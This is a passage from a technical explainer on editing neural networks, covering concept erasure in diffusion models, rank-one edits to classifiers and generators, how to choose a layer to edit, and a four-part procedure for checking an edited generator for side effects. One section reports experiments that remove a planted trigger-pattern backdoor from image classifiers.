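Studies of diffusion models have found similar side effects. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of removing objects and art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For every method, a classifier recognised the removed concept in at most 4.4% of the images generated from ordinary prompts for it. But the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts ranged from 52% to 75% across methods. Methods that seem equally good at removing a concept can therefore do very different amounts of damage to unrelated ones.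 A concept that no longer appears in ordinary outputs may also be only partly removed, and the paper found that more thorough removal tended to harm unrelated concepts more.

### What happened with classifiers

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues applied the rank-one method to image classifiers, where side effects are easier to count. To help a network recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they replaced the road with snow in one picture of a police van, then edited a layer so that the snow produced the same values as the road had.

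The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, but fine-tuning on the same example did not. Santurkar and colleagues checked for side effects by testing the network on the 246 ordinary test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

In a larger test, a program altered one concept throughout a dataset, for example by making wheels look wooden. With three examples from one class, such as cars, editing often cut the errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in that class but typically caused more errors than it fixed in the others, apparently because the model had learned something about cars rather than about wooden wheels.

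Santurkar and colleagues improved the method further by requiring the layer to give the right values over the whole image instead of only where the concept appeared. They suggest that this helps the layer keep its old behaviour everywhere else.

They considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25%. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so an edit could ruin two whole classes and stay within that limit. The separate test on snowy images is more informative because it covers the content that the edit was most likely to harm.

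### Whether locating a concept shows where to edit

All these edits require choosing a layer. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to find where the network represents a concept and make the change there.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the idea on a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier work had picked out 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads worked much less well. This looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads represent truthfulness.

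Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Edits at random heads were now often as good, and about as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 single heads and found five where an edit worked equally well, though none of the five had distinguished true answers from false ones particularly well. The original difference seems to have come from the editing method, not the heads.

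A plausible reason is that all the heads add their outputs to a shared vector, so many of them can supply the same correction. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness is a much broader property than the presence of a dome. But an older study by Hase and colleagues found something similar for factual knowledge in language models. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) summarises their result as showing no correlation between how well one can localise a fact and how well one can edit it.

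The choice of layer still matters. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, made rank-one edits in different layers of image classifiers and found that no single layer was always best. They estimate how much a small edit to each layer would reduce the error, edit the layer with the highest estimate, and repeat this as the network changes.

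One test used classifiers trained on doctored images so that a certain pattern made them give a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the pattern caused the wrong label 99.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on one corrected example lowered this to 73.1%, a rank-one edit in the final layer to 2.6%, and edits in the chosen layers to 1.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rank-one method and only a little from the choice of layer.

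On ImageNet, with one corrected example, editing the chosen layers instead of the final one lowered the pattern's success rate from 3.0% to 1.6% but raised the loss in overall accuracy from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. With 20 examples, the success rate fell to 0.1% and the accuracy loss to 0.2 points.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and Veitch, because Yang and colleagues look for the layer where a small change helps most, which may not be the layer where the network stores a concept. Bau and colleagues did something similar in a generator of kitchen images, where bright windows cause reflections on tables. To reverse this rule, they tried a rank-one edit in every layer and kept the one with the lowest error, which was in layer 6.

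Structural analysis can still narrow the search for layers to edit. The memory view assumes that the activations at each position produce much the same thing whatever surrounds them. Bau and colleagues tested this by generating patches in isolation and comparing them with patches from complete images. The assumption held best in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and from layer 4 onwards in Progressive GAN. Within such a range, it makes sense to try several layers and compare the intended change and the side effects. *HypoLoop* (2026) uses a version of this for other networks, reselecting the weights to edit after each round of validation.

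### Checking an edited generator

*Scalpel and Brush* (2026), which is about editing language models, notes that researchers count an edit as successful only if it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact, and that checking this takes separate control queries. A convenient way to run such controls on a generator is to give the old and new models the same latent variables, and the same pixel noise if the generator adds any. Every difference between the two images then comes from the edit.

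A reasonable check has four parts:

1. Test the intended change on new samples that played no part in the edit. Count how often the target appears before and after, using a different classifier from the one that guided the edit, and look at some images for traces such as the side pieces of glasses.
2. Compare unrelated content in pairs of images from the same latent variables. Mask the area that should change and measure the difference in the rest. The pairs with the largest differences deserve a look as well as the average. Object counts can reveal changes that are small in each image but consistent.
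3. Test rare content separately. Before the edit, search a large batch of samples for unusual images and save their latent variables, then run these through the edited model. The search should use ordinary sampling without truncation.
4. Measure overall quality with FID, precision and recall on a large new sample, bearing in mind that these scores miss many kinds of damage. If the edit removed a feature, compare the samples with real images that lack it. Otherwise even a perfect edit will raise FID.

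Rare content needs its own test because it barely affects averages. Suppose an edit ruins every image of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the samples, with an LPIPS of 0.4 for each. This adds only 0.0004 to the average, which was 0.02 for the spire edit. A batch of 10,000 images would contain about ten ruined ones, which a reviewer would be unlikely to find by chance.

Content that resembles the target should also get extra tests. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that erasing the concept "koala" from text-to-image models left them unable to draw a tree kangaroo properly. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the damage falls mostly on related concepts. It also found that removing one concept may do a lot of harm to another even if removing the second does little to the first, so one has to test each removal separately.

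The whole check has to be repeated after further edits. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), a language model can deteriorate after many edits even if each looked successful by itself, and later edits can damage earlier ones. This can happen even in a single layer. In the two-input example, the second edit undid a quarter of the first edit's change to the output. It therefore helps to keep the original weights and the saved latent variables, and to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version.
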